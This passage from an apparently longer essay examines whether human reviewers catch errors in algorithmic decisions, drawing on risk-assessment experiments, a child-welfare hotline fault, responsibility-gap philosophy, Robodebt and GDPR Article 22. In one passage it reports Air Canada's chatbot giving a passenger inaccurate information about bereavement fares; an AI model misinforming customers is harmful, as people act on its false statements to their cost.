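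As with the refused benefit claims, a higher total number of errors doesn't settle whether review is worthwhile. If the 150 corrections prevented wrongful dismissals and the 190 mistakes kept on workers who should have been dismissed under the company's rules, review would still be worthwhile as long as wrongly dismissing a worker was at least 27% worse than wrongly keeping one.

Careful review is also expensive. At six minutes a case, 10,000 cases take 1,000 hours, so a company that handles that many every day needs 125 reviewers working eight hours each without a break. If they catch 150 errors a day, the company pays for nearly seven hours of work per error. If reviewers had thirty seconds a case, as Marta's manager did, eleven would be enough. A company that chooses eleven saves 114 salaries and can still say that a person approves every decision, so the review can become a formality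 even if nobody intends it to.

### Reviewers with no more information than the tool

The values of *c* and *f* in these examples are invented, but experiments give some idea of how well people judge a system's outputs in practice. Green and Chen built a risk assessment from US court records and tested it with 554 people recruited online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each one was to fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw the tool's prediction.

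The researchers knew whether each defendant had broken the terms of release, so they could score each estimate. The score was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. For a defendant who kept to the terms, a prediction of 0% risk scored 1 and a prediction of 50% scored 0.75. Participants earned more money for higher scores. The researchers also counted *false positives*, which were high-risk predictions for defendants who kept to the terms, with 50% as the threshold for high risk.

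| Who made the prediction | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the tool's prediction | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People did better with the tool than without it, but worse than the tool alone. If judges behave like these participants, a court that now relies on unaided judges might reasonably expect the tool to improve their forecasts. But the results don't support the claim that a human check makes the tool's forecasts safer.

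Participants were also poor judges of when to trust themselves. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the tool's accuracy were not clearly related to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw. Of the 156 people who described their strategy, only ten said they had followed the tool completely, and that group had the highest average score.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, then tested whether a different presentation would help. This time 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged loan applicants, with 40 cases each. Some saw no prediction and some saw it as a plain number. Others got one of four variations:

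- The form already had the tool's prediction filled in, and participants could change it.
- Participants made their own prediction first, then saw the tool's and could revise their answer.
- The prediction came with an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the risk.
- Participants learned after each case what had really happened.

Participants did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the tool's. For defendants, this closed 60% of the performance gap between unaided people and the tool, compared with 46% when participants saw only the tool's number. For loans, the figures were 82% and 68%. Participants still did worse than the tool in both settings.

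Explanations didn't make people significantly more accurate than the number alone did. Learning the outcomes made them less accurate, even though feedback is a standard part of training. This is probably because every outcome was a yes or no. After the first case, many participants started predicting close to 0% or 100%, as if the right answer had to be certain. But a 30% forecast isn't necessarily wrong if the defendant is arrested again.

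Green and Chen also tested whether people relied on the tool more when its predictions were better. Participants saw a prediction in ten combinations of setting and presentation, but they relied more on better predictions in only one, when they judged loans and saw explanations. In three of the combinations involving defendants, they relied on the tool *less* when it was more accurate. Courts have assumed that people are better at this. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court told courts to use discretion when applying a COMPAS score to an individual defendant. Green and Chen argue that such discretion requires an ability to judge predictions that people don't reliably have.

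However, participants in these experiments had little information that could help them catch an error. The profiles of defendants contained the five facts that the tool used, plus race and gender, and the profiles of borrowers contained the same seven facts that the tool used. Participants never met a defendant, phoned an employer or found a mistake in a file. They could do better than the tool only by drawing better conclusions from much the same information, which tools of this kind are good at. The participants were also members of the public rather than judges or loan officers. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against asking people to second-guess a forecast from the same data, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who can find new information.

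### Accepting the advice that fits

An average can also hide who is harmed by a reviewer's mistakes. People may accept a system's advice when it fits what they already believe and question it when it doesn't. Suppose Marta's manager thinks that agency workers are lazy. He approves "dismiss" for them without checking, but checks carefully when the software names someone he has lunch with. Agency workers would then be wrongly dismissed more often than the people he has lunch with, even if the software made errors about both groups at the same rate.

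In their first experiment, Green and Chen found that the tool's influence on participants differed by the defendant's race. They measured influence on a scale where 0 means people ignored the tool's prediction and 1 means they adopted it. When the tool predicted a higher risk than unaided people did, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it predicted a lower risk, its influence was almost the same for both groups. Participants also raised the tool's estimate in 30% of cases with Black defendants, compared with 22% of cases with white defendants.

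Not all of this was a direct response to race. When participants departed from the tool's estimate, they seemed to react to facts such as earlier arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. But the tool had already taken these into account, so participants who raised the risk estimate because of a criminal record were counting it twice. A reviewer with no prejudice could make this mistake, and it would still affect Black defendants more.

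In the second experiment, asking people to make their own prediction first reduced the difference in the tool's influence between Black and white defendants. When the tool predicted the higher risk, the gap was 0.38 with the plain number and 0.07 when participants had predicted first. Those who predicted first may have been less able to use the tool's number to support a suspicion.

Some evidence suggests that judges are selective too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Kentucky, where judges in whiter counties followed the risk assessment more often, and where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also cite a study of Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and tended to discount mistakenly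 harsh ones. Selective acceptance can therefore work in a defendant's favour, and the Maryland judges apparently noticed something wrong with the harsh recommendations even though they missed many of the lenient mistakes.

### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a fault in software used by a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each report's risk from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn the report away.

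The county later discovered that some of the tool's database searches had wrongly returned zeros. Most of the scores workers saw were still correct or close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and examined how workers had handled 11,802 reports. Researchers rarely get such an opportunity, because it would be unethical to deliberately show false scores in real child abuse cases, and they had this one only because the county was open about the fault.

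The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The call workers also seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families decided to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases, but in only 15% of the rest. This suggests that the call workers had recognised families who needed help, rather than agreeing with the correct score by chance.

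The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. The difference is in the right direction, but not large. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to what workers did.

Putting these percentages straight into the review formula would be a mistake, because the score measured long-term risk, while workers were also supposed to consider things like what the caller had said and whether somebody had investigated the family recently. So a worker may have been right to turn away a report even when its high score was correct.

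### Why the call workers did better

The most important difference between the hotline and the online experiments is probably that the hotline workers had independent evidence. They heard the call and could search the county's records themselves. When the tool wrongly read a family's history as zero, workers could still look up the correct history on the system. Marta's manager would have had the same kind of evidence if he had seen the stock counts.

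The errors were also easier to find, because somebody can check in a few minutes whether a record is missing. When the tool erred in Green and Chen's experiments, the facts were usually right, but the defendant did something that those facts made unlikely. Participants could not have found those errors in a profile, however carefully they read it.

The workers were experienced too, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that they had time to inspect the data. The researchers also point out that the tool displayed a score without the facts behind it, which sounds like a defect. If it had listed those facts, workers might have spotted the zeros. Or they might have trusted the list, stopped looking at the original records, and missed more. We can't tell which from this study, because it was retrospective and nobody varied these conditions one at a time.

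Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another favourable result, from a field experiment in lending by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher there. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI system's recommendations critically than when encouraged to accept them automatically. In some cases, disagreeing with the system led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers. This fits the hotline study if the officers knew things about applicants that the system didn't, as the research on soft information suggests they sometimes do. The same encouragement seems less likely to help someone who has only the system's own data, and might just lead them to override correct recommendations more often.

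### Losing the skill to disagree

The Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a family's records without a score. Later workers may lack this advantage, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Their data end in December 2017, less than a year and a half after its arrival, which is too soon to know.

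An organisation could lose this skill in two ways. An experienced worker may get out of practice because she now looks at the score first and investigates only when it seems odd. Her replacement may never learn the skill, because the hard cases that would have taught it now come with an answer. Neither loss need show up while the system works well. If both workers approve the same correct outputs, their records look identical until something goes wrong, such as the database returning zeros.

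However, using a tool doesn't have to make people worse at predicting. In Green and Chen's second experiment, participants who made a prediction before seeing the tool's soon improved. Their unaided first answers scored 0.772 for defendants, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the tool, and 0.799 for loans, compared with 0.757. They seem to have learned by comparing their answers with the tool's, which people can't do if they see the tool's answer first.

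But over 40 cases, those participants were learning to predict more like the tool. A reviewer also needs to recognise when the tool is wrong, and she may not learn that from the tool. At Marta's warehouse, a manager could study a thousand scores and become very good at guessing the next one, but he would probably still have guessed "dismiss" for a picker at 91. To suspect the scanner, he would need to have spent time on the warehouse floor, where he could have seen how fast the picker worked.

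## Who is held responsible when a system and a person decide together

Suppose the warehouse eventually finds the faulty scanner and admits that Marta should have kept her job. Everyone involved has an excuse. The manager had no time to check, the developer's software calculated correctly, and the director had never heard of Marta. If all of these excuses are good, nobody is to blame for wrongly dismissing her.

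### The argument for a responsibility gap

The best-known argument that machines will make this happen more often comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between suitable alternatives.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine meets these conditions because the manual tells her what the machine will do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
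3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour. The manufacturer can't predict what it will do, and the operator has no manual that describes it.
4. So when such a machine does harm, perhaps nobody had enough knowledge and control for it to be fair to hold them responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third step, Matthias imagines an office tower lift that learns from traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had adjusted its own settings in a way nobody could have foreseen. Matthias thinks that a human check is often impossible, because some of these machines are meant for clinics without a pathologist,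 and others act too fast for a person to follow.

The argument barely applies to Marta's software, because it followed a fixed rule. But suppose her employer buys a system that retrains itself every week on the records of workers who later performed badly. By October, it has learned to recommend dismissal whenever a worker's pick rate drops suddenly, even though a broken scanner causes the same drop. The developer didn't write that rule, and the manager can't see it.

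Even in this version, the developer may have known enough to be responsible. He could predict that a system like this would learn some bad rules, even if he couldn't predict which ones. Matthias discounts such knowledge in a footnote, because a statistic about lifts in general doesn't guarantee that any one lift will work. But we often blame people for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as when someone drives too fast past a school. A developer who sells a self-training dismissal system without a way to catch bad rules takes the same kind of risk. Matthias concedes something similar when he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. The gap he describes is therefore clearest where everyone took reasonable precautions and harm still happened.

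### Four gaps with different remedies

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one gap, in culpability, and that there are at least three more. Like Porter and colleagues, they adapt Hart's senses of responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Their example | At the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A crash in which the driver, the carmaker and its suppliers all have a fair excuse | The self-training system learns a bad rule that nobody foresaw |
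| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain to each other why they acted | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | The manager can't tell Marta why he dismissed her |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its actions to a public forum | An agency that relies on a private company's system | None, because the employer is private |
| Active responsibility | People who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and can carry it out | A technology manager who sincerely believes that users' privacy isn't her concern | Nobody thinks that checking scanners is their job |

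A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Software that gives reasons would help the doctor, but not the manager who thinks privacy is someone else's responsibility. If a law made the warehouse compensate every wrongly dismissed worker, Marta would get her money but might still not get an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use *solutionism* to mean the belief that a new technical tool or law can fix the whole problem by itself.

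They also point out that these gaps can arise without machine learning. In public agencies, officials who met citizens face to face used to have a lot of discretion. Much of it has moved to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who handle the data, and the public rarely sees their work. A citizen with a complaint can still speak to an official, but that official may no longer decide very much.

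*Owning Decisions* (2024) describes a further gap specific to decision support. It concerns *attributability*, or whether an action expresses something about the person who takes it. Marta's manager knew he was approving dismissals and could have refused, so he may deserve blame for carelessness. But he had no opinion about Marta for her dismissal to express.

### Whether there is a gap at all

The philosopher Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap, arguing that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cope with new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm back to people, we can hold them responsible, so there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, it is a mistake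 to demand that somebody be blamed, so again there is no gap. After an earthquake, for example, people grieve without thinking that a culprit is missing.

The first half of the dilemma is convincing, and it probably covers most decisions about people, because somebody chose to buy the system and decided how much time the reviewers would get. The second half is weaker because Marta's employer chose to put software between itself and its workers, whereas nobody chooses an earthquake. If the employer set things up so that no individual ever knew enough to deserve blame, Marta can also complain that there is no one to blame.

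Tigard says we can respond to harm by holding designers, programmers or users to account, or by improving the machine. In response, *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) argues that it is hard to match designers' penalties to the harm their neural network caused, since nobody fully understands how the network works. The paper adds that fixing a network after it fails doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe ones.

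Another way to play down the gap is to accept that it exists but deny that it matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this as long as the engineers took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept the same for AI if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. People broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but lawyers still disagree about what it means for AI.

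*Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that people hold each other responsible all the time despite gaps in knowledge and control, but says he doesn't explain what justifies this. It argues that the practice is justified because being held responsible makes people more responsible. Blaming the director for a broken scanner she never thought about may be a little unfair to her, but the next director will probably have the scanners checked.

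Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, letting a machine choose might spare a doctor a terrible burden. Few employment or benefit decisions are like this. Nobody had to dismiss Marta, and checking the stock counts would have shown the right answer.

Even when a person can't check a system when a decision is made, he may have had a duty to check it earlier. In *Designing for Responsibility*, Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022) describe officials who depend on a system so completely that they have no independent reason to overrule it. Such an official ought to find out whether the system is acceptable before agreeing to rely on it, and the more harm a mistake could do, the more thoroughly he should inquire. Designers have a duty to build systems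 that let officials meet these obligations. On this view, Marta's manager should have asked how the software worked when the company first gave him the Friday list. A junior manager might reasonably fear for his job if he asked too many questions, which is a reason to place more of the duty on the director.

### Too many people, or the wrong one

Political theorists were writing about the *problem of many hands* by 1980, decades before machine learning was widely used. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone whose part was large enough to deserve much blame. Marta could be dismissed by mistake even if her maintenance team, data team, director and manager all did their jobs to an ordinary standard. A new system involves more people, such as its developer and whoever supplied its data.

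One solution is for somebody to take responsibility for the whole outcome. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities used a self-learning system to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. Sattlegger and colleagues report that its indicators included income and citizenship, and that families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature. The prime minister and his government eventually stepped down. Their resignation was a consequence for people who had the power to prevent the harm, though it didn't show which official had done what.

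Blame may also fall on whoever was nearest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even if she could barely control it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

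A well-known example is the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, in March 2018. The car was an Uber test vehicle with an employee at the wheel, whose job was to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, draw on the official investigation to describe the last few seconds before impact:

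- **6 seconds:** The operator was looking down, allegedly at her phone.
- **5.6 seconds:** The system detected the pedestrian crossing the road. Its programmers hadn't prepared it for jaywalkers, so it spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other".
- **1.5 seconds:** It predicted a collision for the first time.
- **0.2 seconds:** It concluded that it couldn't avoid her and gave the operator her first warning, leaving her about as long as a person takes to react.
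- **0.02 seconds:** The operator took the wheel.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. The operator was partly to blame, because she might have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. But a person who has done something wrong can still be a moral crumple zone. She alone faced criminal punishment, although the investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company had given her the nearly impossible job of staying alert for long periods with nothing to do.

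Something similar could happen to Marta's manager. If a tribunal embarrassed the company, the company could dismiss him for failing to review the list properly. The charge would be true, but nobody could have reviewed the list properly in the time he had, and the next manager would get the same list.

### Blaming the software and blaming the person

An organisation can avoid responsibility by saying that the system acted on its own, or by saying that a person made the decision. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, claims that institutions choose whichever explanation is more useful at the time. Her two main examples are Air Canada and the software company Workday.

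In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced fare after booking, but the airline's policy didn't allow this and it refused to pay. Air Canada argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$800.

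The tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning is hard to fault. A chatbot has no money and can't apologise, so if it were responsible for its own statements, the passenger would have had a valid complaint against something that couldn't remedy it.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replies that people are responsible, because its software only evaluates qualifications and employers choose whom to hire.

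According to Montgomery, the judge had already let stand the important claim that a vendor can share liability when an employer hands part of its hiring to the vendor's tools. On 22 June 2026, she ruled that Mobley could also proceed with claims under California civil rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act. These include the claim that the software used gaps in applicants' work history as a proxy for disability.

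At this stage, a judge decides only whether the facts Mobley alleges would break the law if they were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Workday discriminated. Mobley still has to prove that the software disadvantaged people unlawfully and that it affected the decisions about him. Workday could still persuade the court that the employers made the decisions and that it isn't liable for them.

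Montgomery treats the two defences as the same, but Air Canada's would have left the passenger with nobody to hold responsible, while Workday's places responsibility on employers. Courts can punish employers, who are already responsible for discriminatory hiring whether they built the screening tool or bought it. If employers do consider each applicant and reach their own view, Workday's account is correct.

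An applicant can't easily find out whether the person who approved a decision could practically have done anything else, because, as Montgomery notes, the record shows only that the person approved it. Bringing 100 separate lawsuits over 100 rejections would be hopeless for someone out of work, and each employer could say that it turned down one applicant among hundreds for ordinary reasons. If the software did treat some applicants unfairly, the pattern might be visible only to someone who looked at many employers together, and the vendor is in the best position to do that.

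### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more harm than either of these disputes. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. The amount a person was due depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed yearly income. The scheme simply divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

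Suppose Dana is unemployed for the first half of the year, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | 13 fortnights without work | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's real earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Her earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
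| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | A$550 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on her averaged earnings | A$125 | She made no claim |

Dana reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging her pay makes it look as if she received A$425 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so the scheme calculates a debt of A$5,525. Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes, and people who claim unemployment benefits are unlikely to have had steady pay all year.

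Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but an officer normally investigated a mismatch and could ask an employer for pay records. The scheme removed that check. The system sent a letter asking the person to explain the mismatch, and if she didn't reply or couldn't prove what she had earned each fortnight, it generally used the average. Dana would have had to find payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. If she had moved house, she might not have seen the letter. Without the investigations, the government could go from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

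In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at a total of at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It had conceded in a November 2019 test case that averaging alone wasn't a lawful basis for a debt. In the settlement the court approved in 2021, the government agreed to refund what it had collected, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, without admitting liability.

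Taxpayers funded that settlement, which didn't establish who was to blame. The judge thought at the time that a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. A royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, then found out much more. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that averaging didn't comply with the law. Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister. The commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department in charge of the scheme, did nothing of substance when she learned of information suggesting that averaging was illegal.

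The royal commission referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter of its report. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it couldn't penalise those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. Lawyers for the recipients used the royal commission's evidence to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

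Matthias's argument explains very little of this, because the software never learned anything and anyone who had done casual work could have seen what was wrong with the calculation. Robodebt does look like a case of many hands, since ministers, lawyers, managers and programmers all played a part. The evidence hadn't come out by 2021, and it took an inquiry with legal powers to get it, so at that time it might have seemed that nobody in particular was culpable. Marta has no such inquiry, so it may seem that nobody at her employer is culpable either, merely because nobody can make it show its emails.

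### How responsible the overseer feels

Oversight may work badly if the people doing it don't feel responsible for the result, but saying they are responsible doesn't seem to guarantee that they pay attention. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally said they accepted responsibility when using one. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over.

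*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system that limits people's choices also makes them feel less responsible. In a simulation, 274 people each watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, for example in bad weather. They had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine rounds, the safe action was always available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one.

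Afterwards, people left with one action felt much less morally responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. People with two choices felt about as responsible as people with six. As expected, the one-action group took the safe action more often, because the system had chosen it for them. Cutting the choices from six to four or two didn't make people significantly more accurate.

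The groups didn't differ in how responsible they considered the developer. According to the paper's abstract, they didn't differ in how responsible they considered the AI either, but the results section shows a significant difference between the people with one choice and those with six. It is therefore unclear whether people who feel less responsible shift some responsibility to the AI.

In the last round of Faas and colleagues' study, none of the six actions could have saved the drone, yet people who could choose between them still felt more responsible than those who couldn't. This casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that people felt responsible only when they had a *meaningful* choice. Those who could choose may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented, or they may not have realised that the last one was unavoidable. Either way, having options seems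 to be enough to make people feel responsible, even if none would help. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices.

Participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Rejecting everything wouldn't have helped the drone, though it was the only way for people in the one-action group to disagree with the system. Marta's manager was in much the same position, except that refusing would have worked. The participants were volunteers with a simulated drone and nothing to lose, so a manager who knows the people on the list may feel more responsible than they did, or may be more eager to avoid feeling responsible.

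### Tracing a decision and explaining it

Chiodo and colleagues argue that an arrangement that makes a decision easier to explain also makes it harder to say who was responsible. They borrow an idea from the theory of computation, the *oracle machine*, which is a computer that can pause to ask an outside source for an answer. In their version the outside source is a person. A question counts as a *real query* only if the answer can change the set of possible results, leaving aside the person's power to stop the machine altogether. This gives three arrangements, which they illustrate with software that plans a driver's route:

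- *Trivial monitoring* has no real queries. The software offers one route, and the driver can only accept or reject it.
- *Endpoint action* has exactly one, at the end. The software offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- *Involved interaction* has more than one, and perhaps no fixed limit. The driver and the software work out the trip together, from when to leave to how many stops to make.

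Marta's manager was doing trivial monitoring, because he could stop a dismissal but couldn't change it to retraining or a transfer. His contribution is easy to identify, since he pressed one button, but he learned nothing about how the software had reached its recommendation.

Now suppose the software had asked him a dozen questions along the way, such as whether Marta's work had changed recently and whether to compare her with the day shift or the night shift. Each question would have shown him something about the factors the software was using, and one might have led him to the scanner. But if she had still lost her job, it would be much harder to say whether the cause was his third answer, his eighth, or how the software used them. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

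They give good reasons to expect the trade-off but don't prove it is unavoidable. Their definitions come from mathematics, but their claim about responsibility is an ordinary argument that long chains of cause and effect are hard to untangle. Good records could make that easier. If the company had kept all twelve answers and could run the software again, it could change one answer at a time and see which change would have saved Marta's job. This would often help, but it wouldn't settle every case, because several answers might matter only in combination.

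Trivial monitoring makes it clear who pressed the button, but the manager who pressed it may be the least blameworthy person in the chain. A company that needed a moral crumple zone would want an arrangement like this, which always leads back to one identifiable person. Chiodo and colleagues share this worry, and say that the human shouldn't take all the liability in any of the three arrangements.

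For cases where nobody can work out who caused the harm, they suggest learning from British lawsuits over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Many victims had breathed in asbestos at several workplaces, and doctors couldn't tell which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords ruled that each employer should pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. If a court treated Marta's case the same way, it might make her employer pay 60% of her compensation and the developer 40%, without deciding whose mistake had cost her the job.

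Parliament overturned the mesothelioma ruling within months, so that victims could claim the full amount from any one of the responsible employers. Many of the old firms had closed, and under the Lords' rule victims lost those firms' shares of the compensation. Marta would face the same risk if the developer went bankrupt. She would get 60% of her compensation under the Lords' rule and all of it under Parliament's, which would leave her employer to recover what it could from the developer.

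## Laws that require a person to take or confirm the decision

Compensation would reach Marta only after she had lost her job and won a case. Some laws try to protect people earlier by requiring a person to make or confirm certain decisions. Software now influences so many decisions that each law has to specify which ones it covers, usually with a few words such as "solely" or "primarily". Marta's protection depends on how well those words fit what her manager did that Friday afternoon. It also depends on the warehouse's location, which in this example could be Rotterdam, Leeds or Fresno.

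### What Article 22 covers

In Rotterdam, Marta could rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives her a qualified right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her.

The GDPR doesn't define *decision*, and courts have read the word broadly. Marta's dismissal is certainly one. The operations director's choice of 95 as the threshold was also a decision in the ordinary sense, but Article 22 probably doesn't cover it, because it set a rule for the whole workforce and didn't concern any particular person.

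*Solely* is harder to apply. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, which would let a company avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click a button. Under the guidelines, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, Marta's dismissal was probably solely automated, although courts can depart from the guidelines.

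A decision has a *legal effect* if it changes somebody's rights or legal status, as ending an employment contract does. A *similarly significant* decision doesn't change the person's legal position but still affects their life seriously. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention, even though job applicants usually have no legal right to an interview. Software that moved Marta's Tuesday shift by an hour would probably not affect her enough, but she would have a much stronger case if it halved her hours.

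Article 22 has exceptions that let a company leave a decision to software if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

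Marta's employer would struggle to use these exceptions. Regulators doubt that workers can consent freely, since refusing might cost them their jobs. It is also hard to argue that automation is necessary, because a manager could read forty files if he had more than twenty minutes. To use the remaining exception, the employer would have to find a law that authorises automated dismissals.

### When a score is the decision

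Companies could easily avoid Article 22 if one could calculate a score and another could act on it, each saying that the other made the decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) in December 2023.

In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but said the weight of each factor was a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that it only informed lenders, who made their own decisions.

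The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the score was low. The Court was worried that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection. The lender couldn't explain the score to the applicant because it hadn't calculated it and didn't know how SCHUFA had. If SCHUFA's calculation didn't count as a decision, she couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA either.

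The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects. This matters to someone like Marta, who can't object to an automated decision if she believes her manager made it.

The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank. If the bank refuses 980, the score seems to determine the decision. If it refuses 600 and can explain from their bank statements why it accepted the other 400, the score looks more like one piece of evidence. But a careful lender might also refuse 980 people if the score were extremely accurate, so a court would need to know what the bank's staff looked at as well as how often they agreed with the score.

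Marta might not need this ruling, because her employer both ran the software and dismissed her. A Dutch court could find that her manager's click wasn't real involvement. The ruling would matter more if the developer ran the system and sold scores to warehouses, since the developer could then have duties to workers it had never employed. Workday's defence that employers make the hiring decisions would also be weaker in Europe if those employers drew strongly on its software's output.

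### Uber's human reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed each case when it closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The drivers had worked in the UK and Portugal but sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

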